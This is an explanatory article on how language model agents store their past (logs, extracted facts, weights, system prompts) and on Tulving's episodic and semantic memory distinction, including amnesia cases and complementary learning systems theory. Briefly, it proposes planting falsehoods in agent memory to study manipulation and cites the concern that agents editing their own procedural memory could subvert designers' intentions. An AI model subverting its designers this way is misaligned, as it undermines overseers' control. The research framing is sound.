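# Episodic and Semantic Memory in Language Model Agents with Persistent Memory

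## How a language model agent stores and uses its past

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The program gives the model a request, carries out the actions specified in the model's output (such as a web search, a file edit or a reply to a customer), feeds back the results and repeats until the task ends. People now use the same agent for weeks or months, but the model itself retains nothing between calls. Developers therefore save a record of earlier conversations outside the model, and their software copies parts of it into the model's input when they seem useful.

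Engineers describe these records using terms from psychology. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished two kinds of human memory. Episodic memory is memory of particular events one has experienced, with their time and place, such as one's first day at a school. Semantic memory is general knowledge that does not depend on remembering any event, such as the school's address or facts about oneself. In the usual analogy, an agent's saved conversations are its episodic memory. The analogy matters in practice because users count on an agent to keep a goal from one week to the next, remain recognisably the same agent, and resist people who feed it false information. An agent might do these things well with what it learned in training and badly with what it reads in an old conversation, or the other way round.

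### What the model starts with and what it reads

The trained weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the network predicts text well. They hold what the model knows before a conversation starts, such as grammar, geography and how to write Python, as well as its general manner of answering. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) compare memory in brains and models in *From Observation to Intervention*, and point out that ordinary use does not normally change the weights.

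Everything else reaches the model through the context window, the text it can take into account at once. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists what counts towards it: the system prompt, every message so far, tool results, and the answer under way. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's current models take up to a million tokens, enough for several long novels. Even a large window requires selection, because accuracy and recall fall as it fills, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot".

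A session is one continuous run of an agent, and it starts with a fresh context window. Each turn adds text to the window. If the window is nearly full, the program can replace the older turns with a summary, a form of condensation that engineers call compaction. When the session ends, the model keeps none of the text. The next session starts with only the text that the program puts in its window.

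The program nearly always places standing instructions, called the system prompt, above the conversation. They set the agent's role, rules and persona (the named character it plays). A developer usually writes them once, and every session opens with them.

### The write-and-retrieve cycle

The log is the stored record of past conversations and actions. Beside it many systems keep extracted facts, short general statements that a model distils from the log, such as "the user prefers Python". Call the whole store after session $t$ by the name $M_t$, and the record of that session $s_t$. The writing half of the cycle is then

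$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, s_t)$$

where $U$ is the update procedure. The crudest $U$ appends the new record to the old ones. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the cycle in much the same form, though for each step of an agent's work where the formula here takes a session at a time, and wants $U$ to do a good deal more: summarise, remove duplicates, resolve contradictions, sometimes delete. Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, get by with three operations, insert, update and delete. Their agent reads a chunk of conversation, issues a series of these operations as function calls, and the software applies them to the store one after another. What remains after the last call is $M_t$.

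Systems differ in when they write memories. LangChain's *Memory overview*, a guide to a widely used toolkit for building agents, distinguishes writing "in the hot path", while the agent is answering, from writing in the background afterwards. Writing in the hot path makes a memory available at once, but it slows the agent and makes it handle memory and the answer at the same time. Writing in the background avoids the delay, but another conversation may start before the new memories are saved.

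The reading half comes when the user makes a new request $q$:

$$c = R(M_t, q)$$

Here $R$ is retrieval, and $c$ is a piece of text. The program places $c$ in the context window with the standing instructions $I$ and the request, and the model produces

$$\text{answer} = f_\theta(I, c, q)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trained weights. The notation makes one fact plain. $M$ carries a subscript $t$ because it changes with every session, and $\theta$ carries none. The past of this particular user affects the answer only by way of $c$, as words on a page.

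Retrieval commonly converts each entry and the request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then fetches the $k$ entries nearest to the request. Wang and colleagues instead rank entries with a keyword formula and pass the top ones to a model with frozen weights. Both methods use similarity to the request as a rough proxy for usefulness. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and needs a crash report from two sessions ago, but the most similar sentence in the store may be about something else. If $R$ misses an entry, that entry can't influence the answer, however well $U$ stored it.

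An agent's memory system can make a large difference to how many tasks it completes. Du reports results from MemoryArena, a set of tasks that run over several sessions and depend on one another. Agents with an actively managed memory completed over 80% of the tasks, but only roughly 45% when researchers replaced that memory with a long context window alone.

### One remark, followed through the cycle

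OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of changes to ChatGPT's memory, uses a trip to Singapore as its running example. In spring, a user might ask the assistant to remember that they are traveling there in July.

The remark first becomes a log entry containing the user's exact words, the date, and the surrounding conversation, which might include a complaint about the cost of flights or a question about visas. A reader of the log could reconstruct the occasion from these details.

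Next, $U$ may distil it into an extracted fact, such as "The user is going to Singapore in July". This sentence leaves out the conversation it came from, so a reader can't tell whether the user announced the trip or the model inferred it from a question about hotels. ChatGPT's original memory feature wrote such statements during the conversation, mostly when the user gave a strong cue. The newer system, which OpenAI calls dreaming, reads many past chats in the background and revises its statements as time passes, so after the summer the entry becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

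In a later session, the user asks for help with packing. $R$ selects the statement, the program copies it into the context window, and the model answers as if the user had just mentioned the trip. OpenAI also gives an example of this going wrong. A user who is back home in California asks for takeaway food that is still open tonight, and ChatGPT recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore. The fault was in $c$, because the program supplied a sentence that had been true a few weeks earlier but no longer was.

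By contrast, the model's knowledge that Singapore lies near the equator and is hot all year came from training on a great many texts that nobody can now list. This knowledge has no date or speaker attached, it is available to every user of the model, and the program doesn't need to fetch anything to use it. A user can delete a log entry with a click, but according to Salehjahromi and colleagues, no method can yet delete a single association from a model without disturbing related knowledge.

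However, deleting the log entry may not delete the fact extracted from it. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories are stored separately from chat history and can remain after the user deletes the chat they came from. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar separation in Claude, where one feature searches old conversations and another keeps a list of remembered topics. This is a design choice, since an earlier version of Claude's memory did remove the contents of deleted conversations from its summary. When a product stores extracted facts separately from conversations, a false statement can remain among those facts after the user has deleted the conversation that would have shown it was false.

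### Four places where content can sit

| Place | Who or what writes it | When it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The training process | Not in ordinary use | Singapore lies near the equator |
| Log | The agent's software | With every session | The dated exchange about the July trip |
| Extracted facts | Usually a model, working from the log | Whenever an update adds, revises or removes one | "The user is going to Singapore in July" |
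| Standing instructions | A developer, sometimes the user | When someone edits them | "You are a travel assistant. Give prices in dollars." |

These kinds of memory overlap a little. Some agents rewrite their own standing instructions after feedback, which LangChain describes as more common than agents changing their weights. *Mem-α* permanently keeps a summary of at most 512 tokens in the context window, so extracted facts sit where standing instructions usually go.

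A few research systems also write a user's history into the weights. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) describes one that turns past sessions into an adapter, a compact set of adjustments $\Delta W$, and merges it into the model before answering, so that $\theta' = \theta + \Delta W$. Even this system keeps the text of the sessions and retrieves from it, because an adapter of fixed size cannot preserve every name, date and figure. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) addresses how strongly to write such memories into the parameters and how long they should last. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want the transfer from external store to weights to become a regular part of how agents learn. Past chats can also influence the weights more slowly, through later training, since OpenAI may use personal chats to improve its models unless the user switches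 that off. But nearly all agents in use today store recent events in files and do not update their weights to remember them.

### Two meanings of "semantic memory"

In LangChain's guide, an agent's semantic memory is a collection of facts about the user, and its episodic memory is a record of past actions. Du uses the terms in the same way. If a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, the three corrections are episodic records. The agent may derive the rule "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" from them, which is a semantic record. Both kinds of record are text in a store outside the model.

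Other papers use "semantic memory" to mean the model's weights. *Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model* (2024) holds that the knowledge in a model's parameters matches the definition of semantic memory, and treats the text in the context window as episodic memory. *Memory Traces* (2024) likewise refers to a model's "pretrained semantic memory".

Both uses of "semantic memory" are defensible, since extracted facts and weights both hold knowledge without a record of the occasion on which it was learned. But they make it ambiguous to ask whether an agent's semantic memory is harder to corrupt than its episodic memory. In the engineers' sense, the question compares two kinds of stored text, while in the other sense it compares stored text with what the model learned in training. An experiment could show that agents believe a planted fact as readily as a planted conversation, but it would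 not test the weights. The same item can also be semantic memory in both senses. *Mem-α* includes "Whales are mammals" among its sample semantic memory entries, and any current model has also learned that fact in training.

The terms "working memory" and "procedural memory" are also used loosely. Anthropic, Du and *AI Meets Brain* (2025) all treat the context window as working memory, the psychologists' name for what a person holds in mind during a task. LangChain counts the weights, along with the agent's code and prompt, as procedural memory, which in people covers skills such as riding a bicycle. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) calls the split into working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory a default taxonomy for agents, so the labels are unlikely to go away. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) uses the psychological terms only as motivation and classifies systems by what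 they store, where, and for what purpose.

Plain names for the places an agent stores its past avoid most of the confusion over terms. The main comparison here is between the log and the weights, though the same content could also be stored as extracted facts or standing instructions. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 218 papers, makes nearly the same main distinction, between memory outside the model and memory inside it. It is best to keep Tulving's meanings for "episodic" and "semantic", so that the choice of words doesn't settle whether they fit an agent.

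### What treating two stores differently would mean

An agent's log and weights are engineered differently, but testing whether the agent treats them differently requires comparing its behaviour. An experimenter can put a piece of content in the log of one copy of an agent and train the same content into the weights of another, then give both copies the same requests and count how often each acts on the content. If the rates differ, and still differ when the test is repeated with other content, the agent treats the two stores differently in its behaviour.

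Such a comparison can easily go wrong. If retrieval never fetched the entry, the agent could not act on it, and the result reflects $R$. The amount of exposure may also differ, since a log may contain a statement once while training may have presented the equivalent thousands of times in different words. An agent's statement "I remember that you told me" does not show where the information came from, because a model can produce that sentence whatever the source, or with no source at all.

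To study goals, an experimenter can measure how far an agent departs from its task over many sessions, and compare goals that came from training, from the standing instructions and from an old conversation. To study identity, the experimenter can swap the logs of two copies of one model and check whether their traits, choices and descriptions of themselves change with the logs. To study manipulation, the experimenter can plant the same falsehood in each store and record how much effort it takes before the agent acts on it, whether the agent objects, and how many later sessions it harms.

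Moving a sentence from the log to the standing instructions is a useful control, because the wording can stay the same and the model receives it as text in its context window either way. If that move changes behaviour as much as a move between the log and the weights does, the difference between kinds of memory may explain less than it seems to.

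## Tulving's distinction and what amnesia shows about it

The term "episodic memory" came out of a conference in Pittsburgh in March 1971. Three groups presented papers on how people understand language, and all three used a new term, "semantic memory", borrowed from an unpublished doctoral dissertation. In 1987, Tulving recalled thinking that the groups could not be talking about the kind of memory psychologists had studied since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work of 1885. That kind also needed a name, and he found one by dropping the prefix from "nonepisodic" memory, a term in a small book by S. Munsat.

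In his 1972 chapter, Tulving already tied episodic memory to personal events and their time and place, but he defined semantic memory narrowly, as a person's organised knowledge of words and other symbols: their meanings, what they refer to, how they relate, and the rules for using them. Psychologists have since widened the term to cover facts about the world in general. At this stage Tulving distinguished the two by the information they held and where it came from, and he had no data showing that the brain keeps them apart.

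He also changed his mind about the standard laboratory experiment, in which people study a list of words and later report the ones they recall. In 1972 he assumed that it tested episodic memory. Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, gives two reasons why it did not. Experimenters asked what was on the list, but hardly ever where or when a person had met a word. They also assumed that anyone who recognised a word was consciously recollecting the moment of seeing it, but later research showed that people can give the right answer without recollecting that moment.

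### Remembering and knowing

In *Memory and Consciousness* (1985), Tulving tied each kind of memory to a kind of awareness. Semantic memory goes with noetic awareness, which is knowing something. Episodic memory goes with autonoetic, or "self-knowing", awareness, the sense of re-living an event as part of one's own past. Skills go with anoetic awareness, which involves no knowing. A woman who knows that she visited Lisbon as a child because her parents have often mentioned it has noetic awareness of the trip. If she can re-live riding a tram there, with the noise and the heat, her awareness is autonoetic. Tulving held that episodic memory requires autonoetic awareness, a claim De Brigard disputes in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*.

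Tulving and Markowitsch (1998), in *Episodic and Declarative Memory*, accept that a recollection may be hazy or even false and still feel unmistakably like a recollection. They also point out that remembering involves knowing, but people can know something without remembering an experience of it. Someone who remembers three days of rain in London also knows that English weather can be wet, but a person can know that the Sahara is hot without ever having been there.

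Psychologists measure the difference with the remember/know procedure. A participant studies a list of words, and later the experimenter shows her those words mixed with new ones and asks which were on the list. Her picks look the same whether or not she recollects seeing the word, so she also classifies each one. She says "remember" if she can recollect seeing the word on the list, perhaps because "harbour" had made her think of a particular holiday. She says "know" if she is sure the word was there but recalls nothing about the moment she saw it.

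How people study affects the two answers differently. When participants had to keep track of high, medium and low tones while reading the list, they later gave fewer correct "remember" answers but about as many correct "know" answers. This suggests two processes, only one of which needs full attention. But some theorists hold that memories differ only in strength, and that people say "remember" for stronger ones and "know" for weaker ones. Weakening every memory a little would then turn some "remember" answers into "know" answers and some "know" answers into misses, so the number of "know" answers could stay about the same. Such results from healthy people are hard to interpret, and Tulving based much of his case on evidence from brain damage instead.

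### The case of K.C.

The 1985 paper drew on the case of a patient it called N.N. Later papers call him K.C., and *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) gives his name as Kent Cochrane. He drove a truck and checked the quality of machine parts for an engineering company. In October 1981, aged 30, he rode his motorcycle off the road on the way home from work. He was unconscious for about three days, and surgeons removed a blood clot from the left side of his head. Around the seventh day, he seemed to recognise his mother.

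Tulving, Schacter and colleagues (1988), in *Priming of Semantic Autobiographical Knowledge*, interviewed K.C.'s family and three former co-workers about his life, then questioned him about it over several months. He could not recollect a single event from his life, even with detailed reminders. He had no memory of the week in 1979 when he and some 240,000 other people stayed away from their homes after a train carrying deadly chemicals derailed nearby. Nor did he remember breaking his shoulder in a bar fight and then riding his motorcycle home for two hours. He described his mind as "blank" when he tried to think about either his past or his future, though later tests found that he could still weigh a small reward now against a larger one later.

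Much else survived. His IQ was 94, his speech was normal, and he could play bridge. He could explain how to change a flat tyre but did not recall ever changing one. He knew which schools he had attended, where the family's summer cottage was, and that his brother had drowned in 1975.

When asked for the saddest moment of his life, K.C. said it was when his brother died. He remembered nothing of the circumstances, so Tulving and colleagues concluded that he had worked out the answer from facts he knew. When he had no relevant fact to work from, he could not answer; for example, he could never name the most interesting book he had read, although he had been a keen reader. People without brain damage can also answer questions about their past from general knowledge, so a correct answer about an event does not by itself show that the person remembers it.

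The researchers also watched some of his old knowledge come back. In the first weekly session they showed him a photograph of a film die, a large machine he had worked with, and he guessed that it had something to do with a computer. Forty-five minutes later, after a vocabulary test that happened to include the words "film die", he identified it and explained what it did. The following week they showed him a picture of himself standing beside the same machine, adjusting a sensor. He was amused, but he could not say what he was doing in it or why anyone had taken it.

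Technical terms from his old job followed a similar course. He called 5 of 11 terms familiar in the first session and all 11 from the second onwards, and by then he could define 10 of them. The list also contained 4 terms he had no reason to know. All 4 felt familiar to him by the last session, but he never defined any of them. Repetition alone could make a word feel familiar, but he must have learned the meanings he gave before the accident. The researchers also described real incidents from his life in every session, but he kept denying that he knew anything about them.

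### Whether he could learn new facts

One objection is that K.C. may have kept facts better than events because he had rehearsed them more often, since people use the name of their school for years but a bar fight happens only once. Tulving replied that K.C. could still tell stalactites from stalagmites, which he can hardly have practised much, but could not remember a week-long evacuation. He conceded that the rehearsal explanation remained logically possible. In two experiments in the early 1990s, researchers addressed it more directly by teaching K.C. things he had never known.

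In one, the researchers taught him 64 three-word sentences, such as "reporter sent review", over many widely spaced trials, and then tested him by leaving off the last word. In the other, they taught him 96 joke definitions, such as "a servant in name only" for "bridesmaid". He learned a substantial share of both sets and kept it for weeks and months. He never remembered a visit to the laboratory, though each had lasted hours, so he didn't know where the new knowledge had come from. He had seen each fact for only a few seconds at a time, rather than practising it for years.

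K.C. learned very differently from a healthy person, however. According to Gao and colleagues, who review nearly three decades of work with him, he needed many repetitions of meaningful material, arranged so that similar items did not interfere with one another. What he learned was usually inflexible, and he could not retrieve it in a new situation. He learned a few facts about people, vocabulary and his own character this way. The experiments therefore show that a person can learn facts without remembering any occasion on which he encountered them, but not that he can do so at anything near the normal rate.

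### H.M. and the children who learned at school

For decades, most researchers based their picture of amnesia on a different patient, H.M. To treat his epilepsy, a surgeon removed large parts of the medial temporal lobes, a region that includes the hippocampus, from both sides of his brain. After a 1957 report on his case, he became the most famous amnesic in the world. He had trouble remembering both new events and new facts, so researchers grouped the two as declarative memory, meaning memory whose contents a person can state. In Tulving's view, H.M.'s kind of amnesia may have made it impossible to see any separation between them. He notes that the neurologist J. M. Nielsen reported two separate kinds of amnesia in 1958, one for personal experiences and one for learned facts, but that almost nobody paid attention.

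The case for grouping episodic and semantic memory together weakened in 1997, when Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with damage to the hippocampus dating from birth or childhood. A 2020 review, *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, puts the injuries at birth, age 4 and age 9, while *Slowly learned but not forgotten* (2025) has two of the three injured at birth. All three had great difficulty remembering what happened to them from day to day, yet they had learned to speak, read and write, and had made near-normal progress through ordinary schools.

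One patient with this condition, known as Jon, often travelled to Vargha-Khadem's laboratory in London by underground train. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018) describe in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* how he once had to climb 171 steps because the station's lift was broken. When he arrived, he did not remember the climb and said he had taken the lift. Asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He had learned from visits he could not remember that he usually took the lift, and he applied this generalisation to a day when it was false.

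A larger group of eighteen such patients shows the same contrast. Their average IQ was 95, and their literacy, numeracy and vocabulary were normal, but they scored 61 on a memory scale whose population average is 100. Matched controls scored 108.

It is less clear how they acquire their knowledge, because they learn slowly in the laboratory. In one experiment, healthy participants needed three rounds to learn a set of new facts reliably, while Jon could recall only half of them after six. Twelve weeks later, he recalled 33% of the facts from the second session and the controls recalled 41%, a difference well within the normal spread. The gap had narrowed because the controls forgot most of what they had learned, while Jon kept most of the smaller amount he had learned. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that remembering the lesson itself helps healthy people recall the facts at first, but that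 this help fades.

Age at injury seems to matter a good deal. A woman known as P.S. suffered comparable damage at 40. She kept her older knowledge but did poorly with words and celebrities that became known after her injury. Elward and Vargha-Khadem think a very young brain can reorganise around the injury in a way an adult brain cannot, though nobody had yet given the same tests to people injured early in life and people injured as adults.

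### What a dissociation does and does not show

A dissociation is a finding that one ability is lost or changed while another stays intact. Tulving argued that it is hard to imagine how an injury could destroy all memory for events but spare knowledge of facts unless the two were already separate in the healthy brain.

However, losing one kind of memory while keeping the other doesn't by itself show that the two depend on separate systems. A sprained ankle can stop someone from running but not from walking, because running puts more strain on the same ankle. Recollecting an event might likewise place more demand on a single memory system than knowing a fact does, since the event happened only once and includes a lot of detail. The tests may also differ in difficulty, and Elward and Vargha-Khadem concede that nobody has equated the measures of the two kinds of memory.

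Patients with the reverse pattern help to exclude this explanation. *Neural activations and representations during episodic versus semantic memory retrieval* (Tibon, Greve and colleagues, 2026) cites semantic dementia, which begins near the front of the temporal lobes. Patients lose their knowledge of what words mean and what objects are, while their memory for events seems relatively intact until later. Early Alzheimer's disease typically has the opposite effect. If each ability can fail while the other remains relatively intact, neither can be merely a harder version of the other. Memory for events must depend more on at least one component, and knowledge must depend more on at least one other.

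This still doesn't show where those components are in the brain. K.C.'s injuries were widespread, and in 1988 Tulving and colleagues guessed that damage to his frontal lobes had caused him to lose the memories of his past. They could not tell whether the hippocampus was involved. After he died in 2014, Gao and colleagues examined his brain and found the left hippocampus 83% smaller than in healthy people of his age and the right one 91% smaller. They also found damage to the frontal and occipital lobes, the thalamus and the tissue around the hippocampus. The damaged regions were probably not essential to the abilities K.C. kept, but any of them, alone or together, could be responsible for the ones he lost.

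It is also unclear exactly what K.C. lost. He did poorly when asked to retell fairy tales and Bible stories in detail, although these have nothing to do with his own past. He could place the streets of his neighbourhood correctly on a map but could not pick out photographs of houses he had often visited. He may therefore have lost a general ability to assemble detailed scenes and stories, and with it the ability to relive events. Tulving's description of K.C. as having lost his sense of himself in time would still be true, but that loss would be a consequence of the more general one.

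Brain scans of healthy people give little support to the idea of two systems. Tibon and colleagues had forty people recall which brand name went with a logo. In the semantic task the right answer was the real brand, and in the episodic task it was a different brand that participants had learned to pair with the logo in an earlier session. The researchers compared brain activity during successful and failed recall, expecting the difference to appear in separate networks for the two tasks. Instead, their data were about 13 times as probable if the networks did not differ in this way as if they did, and a finer analysis of activity patterns favoured no difference by about 23 to 1. When they compared smaller regions in pairs, only 2 of 120 comparisons showed a convincing difference.

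In 2002 Tulving supported his distinction with a series of brain-scan studies in which the right frontal lobe became active when people tried to recall events but seldom when they recalled facts. Tibon and colleagues also found a right frontal region that was more active in successful episodic recall, but they suspect that it checks the results of a search rather than storing the memory. A region can be active in a task without being necessary for it, so scans and injuries provide different evidence. Tibon's participants also rated how much detail they recalled, not whether they relived the study session. Still, anyone who thinks the two kinds of memory are separate stores in the brain now has to explain why retrieval from them looks so similar on scans.

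### One damaged system or two

Larry Squire and Stuart Zola gave the main rival account of the 1997 cases. As Tulving and Markowitsch present it, memory for events and memory for facts are parallel branches of one declarative system, which depends on the medial temporal lobes as a whole. Damage there impairs both branches equally, and the impairment grows with the damage. On this account, Vargha-Khadem's patients could learn at school because they still had some memory for events, which they used slowly and laboriously to build up their knowledge.

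Squire and Zola's argument has some support. The patients' hippocampi still had between 43% and 61% of normal volume, and Jon does remember a very limited number of events. But *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* cites an estimate that a loss of about 40% of the volume already means that nearly all the neurons have gone. K.C. is also hard to explain on their view, because he learned new facts with almost no hippocampus and no recollection of any lesson. Gao and colleagues do mention a very limited amount of learning in him that one might call episodic, but only an extreme version of the argument could use it to explain how he learned dozens of definitions.

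Tulving and Markowitsch answer with a model in which new information enters semantic memory first and can reach episodic memory only through it. Once stored, the information may be in both systems, and a person can retrieve it from either one independently. This reverses the common view that facts are what remains of events after the details have faded. If the model is right, a person with damaged episodic memory can still learn facts, as the 1997 patients did, but a person who cannot take in facts cannot form new memories of events either. With old memories, a patient may lose events and keep facts or the reverse, because retrieval from each system is independent.

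Tulving and Markowitsch adopt Vargha-Khadem's proposal that the hippocampus is necessary for remembering events and that the cortex around it is enough for learning facts. Few theories can accommodate both halves of that proposal, though most could accommodate either one alone. Tulving and Markowitsch also describe two findings that would prove them wrong, neither of which they knew of in 1998. The first would be patients with damage confined to the hippocampus on both sides who remember events normally but cannot learn new facts. The second would be a close correlation across people between how well they remember recent events and how well they learn new facts.

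Their reply refutes the claim that the two abilities must always fail together, because in these patients they do not. Their account of the order of learning is less secure. If patients with semantic dementia can form new memories of events normally while their knowledge deteriorates, information must be able to reach episodic memory by a route that bypasses semantic memory. Slow learning in the laboratory also suggests that memory for events ordinarily speeds up the learning of facts, even if a child's brain can manage without it. Damage can impair one kind of memory and spare the other, but in a healthy person the two work together so closely that separating them takes special methods.

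### The features the distinction rests on

Tulving and Markowitsch list nine ways in which episodic memory is special. Several are about human biology, for example that it develops late in childhood and declines early in old age. Four features carry the distinction itself:

| Feature | What it requires | A memory that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | The memory is of one occurrence, not of what usually happens | Jon's belief that he always takes the lift |
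| Time and place | The memory includes when and where the event happened | A joke one knows without any idea where one heard it |
| Own past | The event happened to the person remembering it | A train derailment one has only read about |
| Awareness | The person has a sense of re-living the event | K.C.'s knowledge that his brother drowned |

The 1972 definition requires only the first three features, and the 1985 revision adds awareness. The choice of definition matters because the features do not always occur together. Scrub jays can learn from particular past experiences of hiding food and coming back for it, but Tulving calls their memory "episodic-like" because nothing indicates that they relive the hiding. An observer can check the first three features by comparing a person's report with what happened, as the researchers did when they interviewed K.C.'s family, but they had only K.C.'s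 own word about his awareness.

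## The case that conversation logs are an agent's episodic memory

K.C. kept his knowledge of the world but lost his memory of the events of his life. A language model without a log starts every session in a similar condition. It can explain how to change a flat tyre, but it has no information about what the user said last week. Once a program adds a log, the agent can answer questions about last week. On this view, the log is the agent's episodic memory because it plays the same role in the agent's behaviour as episodic memory does in a person's, even though one consists of text files and the other of nerve cells.

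Pink and colleagues set out the requirements for such a memory in detail, although they conclude that agents do not yet meet all of them. They define episodic memory by what an agent can do with it and leave out Tulving's autonoetic awareness, so they don't address objections based on awareness. Their example is an agent that helps develop Linux, a software project with decades of history and over 40 million lines of code. The agent would need to recall what changed, who asked for the change and why. The computation needed to process each new token would also have to stay constant as the history grew.

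### Five properties of episodic memory

Suppose a user tells an agent on 3 March not to restart the payments server in office hours, because a restart the day before lost some orders. Pink and colleagues would require five properties of the agent's memory of this warning:

- **Long-term storage:** the agent still has the warning after any amount of later text.
- **Explicit reasoning:** the agent can answer direct questions about the warning and reason from it.
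- **Single-shot learning:** one exposure to the warning is enough.
- **Instance-specific content:** the agent keeps this warning apart from similar ones, such as another in April.
- **Contextual relations:** the memory includes when, where and why the user gave the warning.

They argue that in people, only episodic memory has all five properties. Working memory has all but long-term storage, while semantic memory has only long-term storage and explicit reasoning.

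They grade existing methods for language models against the same list. In the table below, fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) represents the weights, and ordinary text retrieval represents the log.

| Property | Weights, changed by fine-tuning | Context window | Stored text with ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explicit reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
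| Single-shot learning | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Instance-specific content | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Contextual relations | No | Yes | No |

A model's weights lack the properties that make a memory episodic, because fine-tuning needs a set of examples and does not keep the circumstances of any one of them. The context window has all of these properties except permanence. Pink and colleagues doubt that stored text qualifies as episodic memory, because most retrieval systems cut documents into chunks and save little about where each chunk came from. Researchers also seldom test whether such a system can learn from a single event.

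A defender of the log can reply that these are faults in how people build the store. If the software saves every exchange word for word, with its date, its speakers and the conversation around it, a single occurrence creates a lasting record, and the warning of 3 March stays separate from the one in April. The record contains only the context that the software saved, so it still lacks any reason that nobody stated. The agent can reason about a warning only after retrieval copies it into the context window, but a person also has to recall an event before thinking about it. The strongest candidate for episodic memory is therefore the log together with the context window.

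### Why a single fast learner is not enough

There is also a theoretical argument for keeping two stores. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the brain first stores memories in the hippocampal system and later reinstates them in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. According to this theory, now called complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus quickly records single episodes, while the neocortex slowly extracts what many episodes have in common.

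The reason for the division is that neural networks can lose what they have learned when they learn something new, an effect called catastrophic interference. Davis and Gaskell (2009), in *A complementary systems account of word learning*, describe simulations by McCloskey and Cohen of a standard memory experiment. Participants learn word pairs, such as "table–river", then learn new partners for the same first words, such as "table–candle". Learning the new pairs makes people moderately worse at recalling the old ones, but it essentially erased the old ones from the simulated networks.

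A network with three weights is enough to show how this happens. Its output is $y = w \cdot x$, where the three inputs stand for the word "table", the first list and the second list. An output of $+1$ means "river" and $-1$ means "candle". After each example, training changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\, e\, x$$

where $e$ is the error (the correct output minus the actual one) and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Set $\eta = 1/2$, which is fast enough to learn a pair in one step. The first pair has input $x_{\text{old}} = (1, 1, 0)$. Training on it moves the weights from zero to $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and the output is $+1$, as it should be.

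The second pair has input $x_{\text{new}} = (1, 0, 1)$. The network's output is $0.5$ where it should be $-1$, so the error is $-1.5$ and the weights become $(-0.25, 0.5, -0.75)$. The network now has the new pair right, but its output for the old pair has fallen from $1$ to $0.25$. The size of the loss is

$$\Delta y_{\text{old}} = \eta\, e\, (x_{\text{new}} \cdot x_{\text{old}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-1.5) \times 1 = -0.75$$

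The last factor measures how much the two inputs overlap. Here they overlap because both contain "table". If they shared no active input, this factor would be zero, and the network could learn the new pair at full speed without any damage. But overlap also lets a network generalise. A network can apply what it learns about robins to thrushes only because it represents them similarly.

The other remedy is to learn slowly and keep mixing old examples with new ones. If training alternates between the two pairs, the weights settle at $(0, 1, -1)$, which give both correct answers. But this takes many repetitions, and the old examples have to remain available in the meantime. According to the theory, the hippocampus stores them as episodes, in codes that hardly overlap, then replays them, partly during sleep, so that the neocortex can learn from them gradually.

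The theory explains why damage to the hippocampus usually harms recent memories more than old ones. Davis and Gaskell take this pattern to mean that transfer to the neocortex takes several years in people. The theory also allows some slow learning without a hippocampus, such as K.C.'s. Two other patients with almost complete damage to the region could sometimes look at a set of faces and pick out people who had become famous since their injury, though they did far worse than healthy people.

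The division of labour is less clear-cut than the original theory suggests. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* points out that people can often learn the regularities in a set of experiences within minutes, and that the hippocampus seems to take part. A fast store may therefore help learn regularities as well as keep single events.

Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland argue in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* that any intelligent agent, not just one with a brain, must have both kinds of system. A language model's weights resemble the slow system, because training adjusts them gradually over a vast number of examples and every piece of knowledge shares weights with many others. Pink and colleagues report that when researchers edit one fact after another directly into the weights, the edits interfere with each other and cause catastrophic forgetting.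 An agent that trained hard on each conversation as it ended would run the same risk. Adding a line to a log is safer because it leaves the other lines unchanged.

Most agents, however, have only part of the arrangement the theory describes. They do not replay the log to update the model's weights, so a pattern that recurs across a hundred conversations stays in the log or, at best, becomes an extracted fact. This gap is one reason Pink and colleagues regard current agents as incomplete.

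### Two designs from 2023

Engineers had begun to build on the distinction before this argument appeared. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA, 2023) divided an agent's memory into working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory. In this framework, working memory includes the agent's active goals, and episodic memory can hold the moves of a past game.

Like LangChain, CoALA counts the weights as procedural memory, whereas the position here treats them mainly as the counterpart of general knowledge. Weights hold both skills and knowledge, so either label is incomplete. CoALA also describes how experience can become knowledge. In the Reflexion system, a model reviews failed attempts at a task and stores conclusions such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen" for the agent to use next time. CoALA treats changing procedural memory as much riskier than adding episodes or facts,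 because such changes can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that CoALA names two kinds of long-term memory but gives them the same rules. A research finding should stay in the store until better evidence replaces it, while a record that the user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it proves to be part of a lasting pattern. If the software updates and deletes both kinds of entry in the same way, the labels don't affect what the agent does.

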